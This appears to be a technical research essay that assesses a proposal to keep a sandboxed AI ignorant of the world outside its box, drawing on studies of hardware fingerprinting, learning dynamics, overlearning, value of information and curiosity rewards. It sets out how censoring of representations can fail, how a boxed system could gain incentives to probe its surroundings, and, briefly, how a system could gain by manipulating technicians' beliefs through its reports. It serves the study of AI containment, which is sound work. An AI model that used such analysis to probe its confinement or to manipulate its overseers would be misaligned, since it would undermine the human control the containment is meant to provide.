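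*Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) describes how learned weights "absorb fixed nonidealities" in the hardware. Accuracy falls when the weights are moved to another device. For *Cross-chip transfer in quantum photonic neural networks* (2026), Bashir, Behera and colleagues simulated optical quantum chips and trained the settings of one chip to recognise forged banknotes. Accuracy on that chip was always at least 99.9 percent, but it averaged 67.9 percent on other chips of the same design with the largest manufacturing differences tested. Settings trained on a changing sample of simulated chips averaged 93.7 percent on chips not used in training.

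They also derive how large the cost should be when the differences are small. Let ℓ₀ be the average squared error on a random chip if the settings suit only the ideal design, and let *f* be the fraction of that error which adjusting the settings can remove. After training on one chip, the expected errors are

own chip: (1 − *f*)ℓ₀,

any other chip: (1 + *f*)ℓ₀.

With ℓ₀ at 0.05 and *f* at 0.8, the error is 0.01 on the original chip and 0.09 on other chips, because a correction for one chip's quirks adds error on a chip with different quirks. In a separate simulated task, the gap between the two errors was within a few percent of the theoretical prediction at moderate variability, but only 72 percent of the predicted size at the highest variability.

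*The Reciprocal tau-Cell* (2026) reports that weights copied from software into poorly matched analog circuits scored as low as 53 percent, and that retraining the four worst circuits, each on its own hardware, raised their scores to between 88 and 96 percent.

In one sense these weights do contain information about a device. An engineer with the weights and the circuit diagram could probably work out some of the quirks they correct for. But the weights stay fixed after training, and LaVictoire proposes to examine the internal representation, which changes from moment to moment. The network can't read its own weights to determine what they correct for, much as a cyclist may ride straight for years without noticing that the handlebars are slightly crooked.

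Most of this fitting is harmless in the cabinet, and even useful, because the system is supposed to adapt to its own arm, valves and sensors. Apart from its timing, a digital computer next door gives the system much less to adapt to.

### Who identifies the hardware

A network's outputs can reveal the hardware and software it runs on. Zhang and colleagues wanted to let customers check that a company renting out a language model uses the hardware it advertises. They ran the same model on 18 combinations of three GPU types, two number formats and three versions of one software component. They then trained a classifier to identify the combination from the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. From 256 requests, the classifier named the right combination 83.9 percent of the time, against 5.6 percent by chance.

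All the method's errors came from one of the two number formats. In tests on image networks, it couldn't distinguish two older GPUs whose calculations agreed exactly. When the classifier was tested on language models it hadn't been trained on, its accuracy at identifying the number format ranged from 23 to 60 percent, where chance would give 25 percent.

Wimbauer and colleagues later used text alone to identify the type of GPU a model was running on. They tested three small language models on 30 combinations of hardware and software. Their classifier was right every time when the models always output the most probable next word. With random sampling, its average accuracy was 78 percent at the lowest randomness setting and 58 percent at the highest, compared with a third for guessing.

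These results show that hardware affects a language model's outputs, but not that the model can tell what hardware it is on. In both studies, an outside classifier made the inference, using labelled samples from every candidate machine. The model itself runs on one machine at a time and has nothing to compare it to. To draw the same conclusion, it would have to notice its own rounding errors, know the exact answers, and have a record of which chip makes which error.

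### What language models report about themselves

Because language models can answer questions, researchers have asked them about themselves. The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine and colleagues, 2024) is an influential early collection of such questions. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reuses parts of it to test 18 models. In one part, the model chooses which of two plans it could carry out, such as persuading someone by replying thoughtfully or by relying on its beauty. In another, it chooses which of two passages it probably wrote, and in a third, it judges whether its answer is likely to be used in an evaluation.

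All 18 models beat chance on most of the benchmark, with overall scores from 45.8 to 66.1 out of 100. The median model outscored the human volunteers on only one ability, judging whether it was in training, under evaluation or in use. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so current ones may well do better. However, none of these three tasks requires knowing a fact about a processor. For example, a model that has read what language models are can work out that it has no face.

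Models are less reliable at identifying themselves in detail. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested four reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. They named the right family in 314 of about 320 trials, but none gave its exact model name. The older models without such reasoning often could not identify themselves clearly.

An AI system can also answer a question about itself correctly by drawing on general knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested for this by asking models to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back, and comparing the predictions with measurements. They used nine sets of tests and 12 model versions, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. When the models saw only a description of the situation, the correlation between prediction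 and behaviour was 0.04. Showing them the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. The correlation was higher, at 0.28, when the same models answered the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", and higher still, at 0.35, when other models' predictions about themselves were compared with the target model's behaviour. Frontier models were better at predicting AI behaviour but no better at identifying what was distinctive about their own.

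That comparison would be worth making for hardware, because a model that correctly says it runs on Nvidia GPUs in a data centre may only be reporting what most language models run on.

The closest thing to a direct test is whether models can estimate their own speed, which depends on the hardware. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, then timed them. GPT-5's typical estimate was about six times too long. Its estimates correlated with the true times (0.55), while those of two smaller open models showed no significant correlation. In 11 pairs of tasks where the harder-looking one was quicker, GPT-5 picked the slower task only twice. When asked afterwards how long it had taken, GPT-4o said 42 seconds on average for tasks that had taken 8.

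Garikaparthi's explanation is that the models' training text describes how long people take over such tasks, but the models have no access to their own running time. Writing 200 words or word fragments of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre GPU and 20 on a home computer, but the text the model processes is the same in both cases. Stronger models now exist, but they would lack the same information. Any model that can read a clock before and after a task could correct its estimates almost at once, and a cabinet that timestamps every sensor reading supplies that clock.

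Models don't always detect signs of their physical surroundings either. *SayDo* (2026) gave current models control of simulated robots and examined their written reasoning during hazardous tasks. The reasoning included a suspicion that someone was testing them in 19 percent of the episodes that called for a single reply and in 6 percent of those in which they acted step by step. It rarely included any mention that the world was a simulation, although the camera images did not look like photographs. Written reasoning is incomplete evidence of a model's internal representation, so probes might have found more.

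The cabinet's network might learn exactly how late its commands currently arrive without learning that a computer causes the delay. A language model, by contrast, has learned from chip manuals, papers on reinforcement learning and accounts of how laboratories store rewards. It may still lack information about which chip it is running on or how busy that chip is, but one line in a log file can supply those details.

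## Why training favours the near and the obvious

Whether a network learns to represent its computer, or anything else outside the box, depends first on whether training pushes it to. According to a speculative comment under *Censoring out-of-domain representations*, a system doing engineering in a sandbox could have "a strong internal gradient to learn obvious details" about things just outside, and a weaker one toward distant or subtle things until it knows the nearby ones.

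The comment offers no evidence for this, and "gradient" can mean two things. It can mean the training signal that adjusts the parameters, or it can mean a motive, since a system that makes plans might see more to gain from finding out about the next room than about the next town. A system can only seek information deliberately in this way if it can choose what to look at. The training signal acts on any network, including one that makes no plans, and researchers understand it much better than the motive.

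### What the room's temperature is worth

Suppose the cabinet's network predicts the reactor's temperature a minute ahead, and one sensor picks up a faint trace of some outside fact. Let *x* be the size of that trace and *y* the reactor's temperature, each measured from its average, and let *w* be the parameter that multiplies *x*. The average squared error is E[(*y* − *wx*)²]. At *w* = 0, the error changes with *w* at the rate −2E[*xy*]. So training initially changes *w* in proportion to E[*xy*], the covariance, which measures how strongly the trace and the temperature vary together.

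The temperature of the next room has a large covariance with the reactor's temperature, because a cold room draws more heat through the reactor wall. The result of the town's council election has no covariance with any sensor reading, so training never moves any parameter toward representing it, except through coincidences in the data.

Something is therefore "near" if it regularly affects the readings, which has little to do with physical distance. A power station 200 kilometres away is near if dips in the mains voltage cool the heater. The colour of the wall next door has no such effect, so it is about as distant as the election. Rare events are also distant, even when their effects are large. A burst pipe that would ruin a run, but happens once in ten years, adds almost nothing to an average over millions of readings.

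### Strong patterns first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out the order in which deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, learn patterns. They split the relationship between inputs and outputs into separate patterns, each with a strength, *s*, that measures how much of the input-output correlation it accounts for. In the cabinet, one pattern might be that three sensor readings rise together on warm afternoons and the yield rises with them.

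Let *u* be the amount of a pattern that the network has learned, which starts near zero and ends at *s*. In a network with one hidden layer, *u* is the product of two numbers, one from each layer, and training changes each number at a rate proportional to the other. If the two are equal, then

τ d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*),

where τ sets the overall speed. The factor *u* makes learning very slow at first, because each layer has almost nothing to build on. The factor (*s* − *u*) brings learning to a stop once the network has the whole pattern. If *u* starts at a small value ε, the time it takes to come within ε of *s* is approximately

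*t* = (τ/*s*) ln(*s*/ε).

The learning time is roughly inversely proportional to the strength, so a pattern of strength 0.5 should take about eight times as long to learn as one of strength 4. The logarithm reduces this ratio a little. With τ at 1 and ε at 0.001, the times are 12.4 and 2.1, a ratio of about six, which approaches eight as the starting value shrinks. When the network has finished learning the strong pattern, it has learned less than 2 percent of the weak one. The error therefore drops, stays almost flat for a long time, and then drops again. During the flat stretch, an observer could easily conclude that the network had learned all it was going to.

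This fits the order in the comment but not the word "until", because the patterns don't affect each other in this solution. The weak pattern grows at its own slow rate from the first step, and finishing the strong one doesn't speed it up. Saxe and colleagues get this independence by assuming uncorrelated inputs and specially arranged starting parameters, though their simulations from small random parameters stayed close to the solution.

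### After the near facts

A nonlinear network can behave similarly. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) analyses a two-layer network whose target is a sum of many separate parts of different strengths. It proves that the network learns each part abruptly, at a time inversely related to the part's strength. If the strengths fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the tenth part takes about ten times as long as the first. Each part stops contributing to the error once the network has learned it, so a subtle fact eventually accounts for much of the error that remains, even though the push toward learning it doesn't grow.

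Facts about a real laboratory overlap, which makes it harder to predict what a network will learn. Suppose that all the variation in the reactor's temperature comes from the temperature of the next room, which has a correlation of 0.6 with the weather outside. At first, training pushes the network to use both the room's temperature and the weather. Once the network makes full use of the room's temperature, the weather can't reduce its error any further, so training stops pushing it to use the weather. Learning the near fact can therefore remove the reason to learn the distant one. The weather would still help predict tomorrow's room temperature, if the task ever required that.

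In other cases, learning a near fact helps a network learn a more distant one. A fan next door might affect the reactor only while the connecting door is open, so the fan seems irrelevant to a network that doesn't represent the door. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks*, from 2023, measures this kind of dependence with a quantity called the leap, roughly the largest number of new inputs a network must learn at once because no smaller set helps. The paper conjectures that learning time grows as *d* to the power of the leap or 2, whichever is larger, where *d* is the number of inputs, and proves a version for one class of functions. With 100 inputs, a leap of 2 means about 10,000 steps and a leap of 3 about a million, ignoring smaller factors.

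This is the best theoretical support for the comment's "until". But it applies to facts that become useful only in combination with others, and many distant facts are unrelated to the near ones.

### How far the order holds in large networks

Saxe and colleagues tried a small nonlinear network on the same task and found similar learning curves, but warned that this was probably "problem dependent". Later work extended the theory to more realistic designs. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (2025), Zhang, Saxe and Latham studied networks that process images and simplified versions of attention, the mechanism by which language models move information between words. They found that a wide network often behaves for a while like a much narrower one, while its error stays nearly flat, and then starts using one more unit, which may be a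 neuron or an attention head. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes a similar attention model in which each new head learns the most prominent feature that the others have not learned.

Zhang and colleagues also found conditions under which the stages become less distinct or disappear, such as large starting parameters. Their analysis of how learning proceeds covers only two-layer networks. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) proved a related bias towards simple solutions in deeper networks, but their proof covers only the first stage of training. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes the rest of training in such networks as an open problem.

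The order in which a model learns patterns also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns a gradient into a change of parameters. Developers increasingly use an optimiser called Muon, for example to train the language model DeepSeek-V4. Muon evens out the changes it makes in different directions, which removes the advantage of strong patterns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) shows that a model trained with a simplified Muon learns all patterns at the same speed, so it finishes the weak ones first. Learning a pattern of strength *s* takes a time proportional to √*s*, so a pattern of strength 0.5 takes about 35 percent as long as one of strength 4.

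In a test of the real Muon optimizer, the training images were handwritten digits, each with one bright pixel whose position also identified the digit. Ordinary gradient descent relied on the digit's shape for much of training, while Muon started using the pixel noticeably earlier. A sandboxed AI trained with Muon might pick up a faint clue about what lies just outside its box sooner than its developers expected.

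Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, found in October that strong patterns come first again when Muon trains on the usual small random batches of data. The random variation between batches weakens Muon's equalizing effect, so the size of the gradient matters again. In their simplest model, the weaker of the two patterns takes about 2.8 times as long to reach the same fraction of its strength, measured in time that they rescale as the error falls. The stronger pattern's lead is smaller than under gradient descent, but it grows in deeper networks.

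*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence for language models. It followed models with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters through training, and recorded when each first passed a fixed accuracy on each of 91 small tasks. The models learned copying first, then simple changes to words, then basic world knowledge, and they learned multi-step arithmetic late. The order was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs, even when the training data differed a good deal.

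Liu and colleagues built some of the tasks by combining others, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals. The combined task emerged no earlier than either of its parts in 54 of 76 comparisons, before one part in 19, and before both in three, so the dependence is a tendency with many exceptions. The agreement between models also fell substantially when they measured each model against its own best score instead of a fixed threshold.

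*Position* (2026), which reviews research on how training unfolds, raises the possibility that networks learn patterns in this order because of how often the patterns occur, and that common patterns just happen to be simple. For the cabinet, the two explanations mostly lead to the same predictions, since the room's temperature is both simple and always present. They lead to different predictions about a complicated fact that comes up constantly, such as the effect of three technicians' habits on every refill.

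A network can also ignore a useful fact when an easier one works just as well. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues, who joined each image of a handwritten 0 to a picture of a car and each 1 to a picture of a truck. Either half gave the right answer, but the networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit. The 2026 paper examines only the strongest components inside such networks and finds that these generally do respond to the vehicle, so behaviour alone may understate what a network has learned.

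How long the system stays ignorant depends partly on how much data it has. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as compression, in which a more complex feature is worth learning only if it shortens the description of the data by more bits than it takes to describe the feature. Suppose a subtle fact about the building takes 1,000 bits to describe and saves a hundredth of a bit per sensor reading. It becomes worth learning after 100,000 readings, which the cabinet collects in about 28 hours at one reading a second.

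### Facts that no task called for

All this assumes that a network learns a fact because the fact reduces its error. *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, by Congzheng Song and Vitaly Shmatikov, looks like a counterexample. They trained networks on simple tasks with photographs, text and medical records, then trained probes to read other facts from each network's last layers. These facts had little statistical connection with the right answers to the tasks, yet the probes did better than guessing on all seven datasets, five of which appear here.

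| Task | Fact the probe reads | Guessing | Ordinary training | Training with an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from a face | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3% |
| Gender from a face | Which of 500 people | 1.4% | 33.7% | 30.2% |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | Type of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% | 12.6% |
| Age of a tweet's writer | Which of 151 writers | 6.9% | 38.5% | 34.3% |
| Patient's mortality risk | Age group | 16.0% | 32.5% | 32.0% |

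Censoring against an adversary helped in some cases and did almost nothing in others. With the tweets, it also lowered accuracy at the task itself from 76 to 58 percent. Increasing the weight on the adversary didn't reliably help, and for race it made the leak worse. Further processing of the censored representations recovered part of the hidden information.

Song and Shmatikov conclude that censoring cannot prevent overlearning, a stronger claim than their results support. They also tried penalising the amount of information a representation carries. On the scene photographs, this cut the probe's accuracy to 2.3 percent, close to guessing, while task accuracy fell only from 91.4 to 89.8 percent. On another set of photographs, where the task was to identify people, it cut task accuracy from 77 to 30 percent and did not fully stop the leak.

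Their most awkward result for LaVictoire came from gender classifiers trained on faces of a single race and tested on faces of four. A probe could still read race from these classifiers with 61 to 62 percent accuracy, nearly as well as from a network trained on all four races. Because race never varied in training, an adversary would have had nothing to train on, and the same is true of any fact that stays constant. Similarly, if the door to the corridor stays shut throughout training, the network may still respond distinctively when somebody first opens it.

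The probes' scores don't show how much training contributed, since the photographs already contain a great deal of information about race. In a more informative experiment, Song and Shmatikov retrained the networks to recognise the sensitive fact, using 2 to 10 percent as much data as before. Most did better than networks trained from scratch, by up to 15 percentage points for identifying people, so the original training had evidently produced something useful for the other task.

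Song and Shmatikov traced this to the early layers. Networks trained to recognise gender and networks trained to recognise race or identity developed very similar early layers very soon after training began. They suspect that varied data encourages such general features. When they trained a gender classifier on photographs of 500 people instead of 50, with the same total number of photographs, its layers moved further from their random starting point.

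### Useless facts with useful parts

Training reduces error by adjusting parameters and has no separate setting for each fact, which helps explain how it can produce overlearning. In a network trained to predict gender, a parameter that helps detect the edge of a jaw lowers the error, and the same edge is useful for recognising a face. The network therefore learns most of the features needed to identify people, even though it was never rewarded for identifying them.

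In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) separated the sources of such knowledge in the kind of network behind language models, which reads a sequence and predicts the next item at every position. They proved that the gradient at a position is the sum of three parts. The first comes from the immediate prediction, the second from later predictions that use information from that position, and the third from other positions where the same parameters are useful.

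Rofin and colleagues trained one network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next, so representing them doesn't help with the immediate prediction. The network still represented those squares, though less well than the others. The estimated contribution of the immediate prediction to representing them was indistinguishable from zero. Later predictions contributed a little, and shared parameters contributed most. In two simpler tasks, when the researchers blocked both indirect routes, the networks represented facts with no immediate use much more weakly.

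So a network may learn a fact because it will be useful later, or because it takes little extra learning to pick up alongside something useful. This widens the range of outside facts that the cabinet's network might represent. A circuit that follows slow drifts in the reactor's pressure could also follow a slow drift in the mains voltage that has no effect on the chemistry. The network still wouldn't represent the council election, because no trace of the election reaches its sensors, whereas race and identity were already in the pixels.

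### A difference of degree

The comment on gradients also concedes that censoring "isn't robust to extremely capable systems". Censoring gives a system less incentive to learn about the outside world, but doesn't make that learning impossible.

We can check this against the equation for a single pattern. Suppose censoring imposes a fixed penalty of 1 on each unit of a pattern that the network learns. (This is a simplification, because a real adversary's effect depends on how easily it can read the fact.) A pattern of strength 4 then behaves as if its strength were 3, so the network takes about a third longer to learn it and learns it less completely. A pattern of strength 0.5 behaves as if its strength were −0.5, and the network never learns it. Weakening the signal can therefore stop the network from learning a weak fact at all, so the concession understates the effect of censoring here.

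The protection lasts only while the fact's usefulness stays below the penalty. The fact might be three times as useful to a network that can combine the state of the fan with a good model of heat flow. The strength then rises from 0.5 to 1.5, the penalty no longer cancels it, and the network learns the fact even though the fan and the adversary haven't changed.

Larger systems also learn weaker facts when nothing has been censored. In Ren and colleagues' model, the number of parts a network can learn grows roughly in proportion to its width, so a wider network can learn weaker parts after a narrow one has run out of neurons. More data and longer training have a similar effect. Because the order of learning delays subtle knowledge, a system trained eight times longer may still acquire it.

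Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* that a representation useful for one task must reveal something beyond that task's answer, provided the input always leaves some doubt about the right answer. If the representation raises accuracy at the task from 50 to 80 percent, a factor of 1.6, then an ideal probe can use it to predict some other attribute at least 1.6 times as accurately as it could from the answer alone.

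The theorem doesn't identify that attribute, and in the cabinet it could be something harmless, such as the position of a valve. LaVictoire permits any amount of knowledge about the inside of the box, so the theorem doesn't rule out the proposal. The experiments are more worrying. Stadler and colleagues trained networks to predict one of 12 attributes from photographs of faces, then censored whichever other attribute leaked most. They describe a "whack-a-mole" effect, in which censoring reduced that leak, but each time they found another attribute that the representation revealed too well.

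This could happen in the cabinet with the room and the weather. If an adversary stops the network from using the room's temperature, the error that the temperature would have explained remains. Training keeps pushing the network to use anything that explains part of that error, and the weather, with a correlation of 0.6, can explain 36 percent of it. Censoring the near fact therefore restores the reason to learn the distant one. The adversary would prevent some of this, because the weather partly reveals the room's temperature, but the operators might need a second adversary for the weather and a third for the season.

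LaVictoire's baseline model eases this problem. If the baseline includes the room's temperature, the network is free to use it, and training pushes the network less toward learning about the weather. LaVictoire allowed for near and obvious facts to protect performance, and this may also reduce the pressure to learn subtler ones.

None of this helps much with a language model, because its training text determines which patterns are near. In that text, people's habits and even the town's politics may be strong patterns, while the reactor in the cabinet is distant and subtle.

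## Curiosity and the value of finding out

If the system plans its own experiments, it chooses what to look at next, so the pull toward nearby details that the comment under LaVictoire's post describes can also be a motive. The system might seek a fact because it helps with its task, or because developers have added a curiosity reward for learning, whether or not the learning helps. These two motives often lead the system to investigate different unknowns.

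### What the next room is worth

Suppose the cabinet's system has to choose between two reactor settings, and the next room is equally likely to be cold or warm.

| | Room cold | Room warm | Average yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Setting B | 60% | 70% | 65% |

Without knowing about the room, the system can expect a yield of 65 percent whichever setting it picks. If it finds out first, it can use A when the room is cold and B when it is warm, for an average of 75. The value of the information is the difference, 10 points. For a fact *X*, a choice *a* and a yield *U*, it is

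VoI(*X*) = E[max over *a* of E(*U* | *a*, *X*)] − max over *a* of E(*U* | *a*).

A more distant fact, such as whether a factory across town is running, might matter less. Suppose one setting yields 66 when the factory is running and 64 when it isn't, and the other does the reverse. Knowing about the factory then raises the expected yield by 1 point, from 65 to 66. If finding out either fact lowers the yield by 3 points through lost reactor time, the system should check the room and ignore the factory.

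That supports the comment, but only for a system with a short horizon. If the factory's state stays the same for 1,000 runs and the system gives weight to all of them, a single check that loses 3 points gains 1,000. A boxed myopic agent would have much less reason to investigate distant facts than a system planning for the whole year.

Facts that help with prediction may be useless for choosing. Suppose a dip in the mains voltage lowers the yield of both settings by 20 points. A network trained to predict the yield would learn about the dips, but knowing about them wouldn't help a planner choose between the settings, since the same one is better either way.

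A less reliable source is worth less. A weather forecast that matches the state of the room 80 percent of the time would raise the expected yield by 6 points, to 71, but it would add nothing once the system could see the room for itself.

This is a problem for censoring. An adversary may stop the network from representing the room's temperature, but the 10 points are still available. A planner that knows the room's state matters, but doesn't know what it is, has a strong incentive to run an experiment to find out. As with the training signal, letting the baseline model supply the temperature removes that incentive.

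A planner can value a piece of information only if its model represents what that information is about. If the model contains no next room, the planner can't calculate that knowing the room's state is worth 10 points. Thoroughly erasing information about the outside might therefore remove the system's motive to investigate, but partial erasure could leave it aware of exactly what it is missing.

### A test on a diagram

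Often nobody knows the yields in advance. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a test that needs only a diagram of what affects what. The diagram has a node for each uncertain fact, one for the system's decision and one or more for the payoff. An arrow means one thing directly affects another, and an arrow into the decision means the system observes that fact before choosing.

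The test asks whether information can travel along a path in the diagram. A path is normally blocked at any fact the system already knows. The exception is a fact where two arrows on the path meet head to head, so that it is a common effect of its neighbours. There the path is blocked until the system learns the common effect or something it causes. To test a fact *X*, one proceeds as follows:

1. Add an arrow from *X* to the decision, as if the system could observe it.
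2. Treat the decision and all the system's other observations as known.
3. Look for an unblocked path from *X* to a payoff that the decision can affect.

If there is no such path, observing *X* has no value, whatever the numbers are. If there is one, observing *X* is valuable for at least one set of numbers consistent with the diagram. Everitt and colleagues prove both claims for a single decision, so no test that uses only the diagram can rule out more observations. The test applies only to facts that the decision doesn't influence.

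The weather affects the cabinet's yield only through its effect on the room. Knowing the weather may help a system that can't observe the room, but it doesn't help one that can. The council election doesn't affect the yield.

Common effects are less intuitive. Suppose the system can't see the room but reads a thermometer on the cabinet's outer wall. A lamp next door is on half the time and warms the thermometer exactly as much as a warm room does, but it has no effect on the reactor. A low reading means the room is cold and the lamp is off, and a high reading means the room is warm and the lamp is on. Half the time, though, the reading is in the middle, which could mean either a warm room with the lamp off or a cold room with the lamp on. The expected yield is 70 with the thermometer alone and 75 if the system also knows whether the lamp is on. Knowing this helps only because the system has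 a thermometer to interpret, so each new sensor can give a system reasons to investigate things that would otherwise be irrelevant.

The test can prove that a system has no use for a fact, but Everitt and colleagues say it can't compare "the relative strength of different incentives". It therefore can't show whether a system has more incentive to learn about the room than about the factory. The comment's claim that the incentive is strong for near things and weak for distant ones needs a method that measures strength.

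A fact can also influence the system's choices without being worth observing. When the system observes the room, its best setting still varies with the weather, because the weather changes the room. A probe might then find information about the weather in the system's network, even though the system would gain nothing by observing the weather directly.

Everitt and colleagues give a separate test for whether a system could gain by changing something. There must be a chain of arrows from the system's decision, through that thing, to its payoff. The cabinet's system may benefit from knowing the room's temperature, but it can't gain by changing the temperature if nothing it does affects the room. If its daily summary affects what the technicians believe, and their beliefs affect the recorded yield, it could gain by changing those beliefs, which is the manipulation LaVictoire worried about.

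A system that first decides where to look and then which setting to use makes at least two decisions. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, extend the test to such cases by deleting useless observation arrows one at a time, since each deletion can make another arrow useless. Their proof requires, roughly, that the system remember the important things it has seen and done. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, examine systems without such memory. They prove that some of the proposed conditions are necessary, but do not prove this for the rest. A network that keeps only the last few minutes of readings could be one of the cases where the theory is still incomplete.

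### Rewards for learning itself

Developers add curiosity rewards because many tasks give a learner almost no feedback at the start. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent in a simulated maze of nine rooms, with a reward only in the farthest one. With that reward alone, the agent did not find the goal in any trial. When a curiosity reward was added, training usually produced an agent that reached the goal every time. An AI running a chemical reactor faces the same difficulty if it is rewarded only when a batch passes a purity test.

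The agent then maximises the sum of the task reward and the curiosity reward, *i*. Three common versions of *i* are:

- **Novelty:** *i* = 1/√*n*(*s*), where *n*(*s*) is the number of times the agent has been in state *s*.
- **Prediction error:** *i* = (η/2)‖φ̂(*s*′) − φ(*s*′)‖², where φ(*s*′) is a list of features of the next state, φ̂(*s*′) is the agent's prediction of them, and η sets the size of the reward.
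- **Learning progress:** *i* = *L*(old model) − *L*(new model), where *L* is the prediction error on the same recent data before and after an update.

The prediction-error formula comes from *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017). Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity since 1990, also started with prediction error, but proposed learning progress in 1991 because prediction error had a flaw.

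That flaw is called the noisy TV problem. An agent rewarded for its prediction errors will stay in front of a television showing static, because it can never predict the next picture and so keeps earning the reward. A fair coin has the same effect, because even a perfect model of it is wrong half the time.

In an invented example, the system in the cabinet can spend an hour observing one of four things. Prediction error is measured in bits so that the rewards can be compared.

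| What it could observe | Past observations | Error now | Error after an hour | Novelty reward | Prediction-error reward | Learning-progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reactor's heater | 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Hiss from a microphone | 400 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0 |
| A pump running next door | 100 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| A spare valve in the box | 4 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

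A system with the novelty reward would try the valve, which it has hardly ever used. One with the prediction-error reward would listen to the hiss. One with the learning-progress reward would study the pump, whose schedule it has only partly worked out. None of these rewards depends on the yield. Even if the pump had no effect on the reactor, the learning-progress reward would still lead the system to study it, and the pump is the only object on the list that is outside the box.

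Rewarding novelty keeps an agent from being drawn to static only if the agent counts broad kinds of state. If it counts exact microphone readings, almost every reading is new, and the agent keeps earning the full reward for listening to the hiss.

Confinement makes the problem worse. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four reasons why a prediction can fail: the agent has seen too little data, the outcome is random, necessary information is missing or the model is too simple, or training hasn't found the best model. Curiosity is supposed to respond to the first. In a sealed box, some information is always missing, because some readings have causes outside. As the system masters the reactor, a growing share of what it still can't predict will be sensor noise and disturbances from the building. A prediction-error reward would then push it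 toward the readings that carry traces of the outside.

### Attempts to switch off the television

Pathak and colleagues tried to remove the static from what the agent predicts. They trained a network to infer from two successive states which action the agent had taken between them, then used that network's features to compute the curiosity reward. The network tends to discard features that don't help identify the action. Their example is leaves moving in the wind, which the agent can't control and which don't affect it, so the agent should get no reward for them.

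This curiosity reward fits the cabinet best because it favours things the arm can move. It may even ignore the next room. Pathak and colleagues wanted the features to include things that affect the agent but are beyond its control. The *Large-Scale Study* points out that features learned from actions may leave those things out. This omission is a defect in an ordinary robot, but LaVictoire might welcome it.

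The method fails when the agent's own actions produce the randomness. Burda and colleagues tested this in their maze by adding a television and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, both with Pathak's features and with features from an untrained network, though in long enough runs the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal reliably. A valve that makes a noisy sensor jump unpredictably could have the same effect in the cabinet.

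*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* uses a different prediction problem. A fixed network with random parameters turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network is trained to reproduce the list. The same observation always gives the same numbers, so randomness in what comes next no longer matters. The second network's error is high for unfamiliar observations and falls as the agent sees more like them. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Without any game reward, agents consistently found more than half the rooms, and one run found 21.

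The most direct solution is to measure learning progress, but in 2017 Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to do it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes a way for modern agents, inspired by evidence that people monitor their own learning progress while exploring. The paper still describes reliable exploration near noisy televisions as an open problem.

A related reward is based on information gain, the size of the change in the agent's beliefs. *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time Through Self-Invented Experiments* (Herrmann, Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2022) describes a system that designs yes-or-no experiments, predicts the answers, and is rewarded according to how much each result changes its prediction. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 90 percent, the answer is "no", and it revises the probability to 40 percent. The information gain is about 1.08 bits. If it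 starts at 50 percent and ends at 45, as it might after a coin toss, the gain is less than a hundredth of a bit. The reward is therefore largest when a result overturns a confident belief.

A small penalty for each step makes the system prefer the simplest and shortest experiments that still surprise it. Herrmann and colleagues expected the experiments to get longer as the short ones became predictable. This resembles the order in the comment, but is based on the number of steps rather than distance. In the cabinet, nearby objects usually take fewer steps to test, though a change in the mains voltage may be easier to observe than the inside of a sealed bottle.

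### What curious agents have done

The *Large-Scale Study* trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. Agents using Pathak's features scored higher than random play in 75 percent of the Atari games, although they never received the score. In a few games the curious agent did worse than random play. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity often raises the score because game designers arrange novelty to lead players toward the goal. Nobody arranges a reactor's surprises this way, so the results for games probably overstate how well curiosity would guide chemistry.

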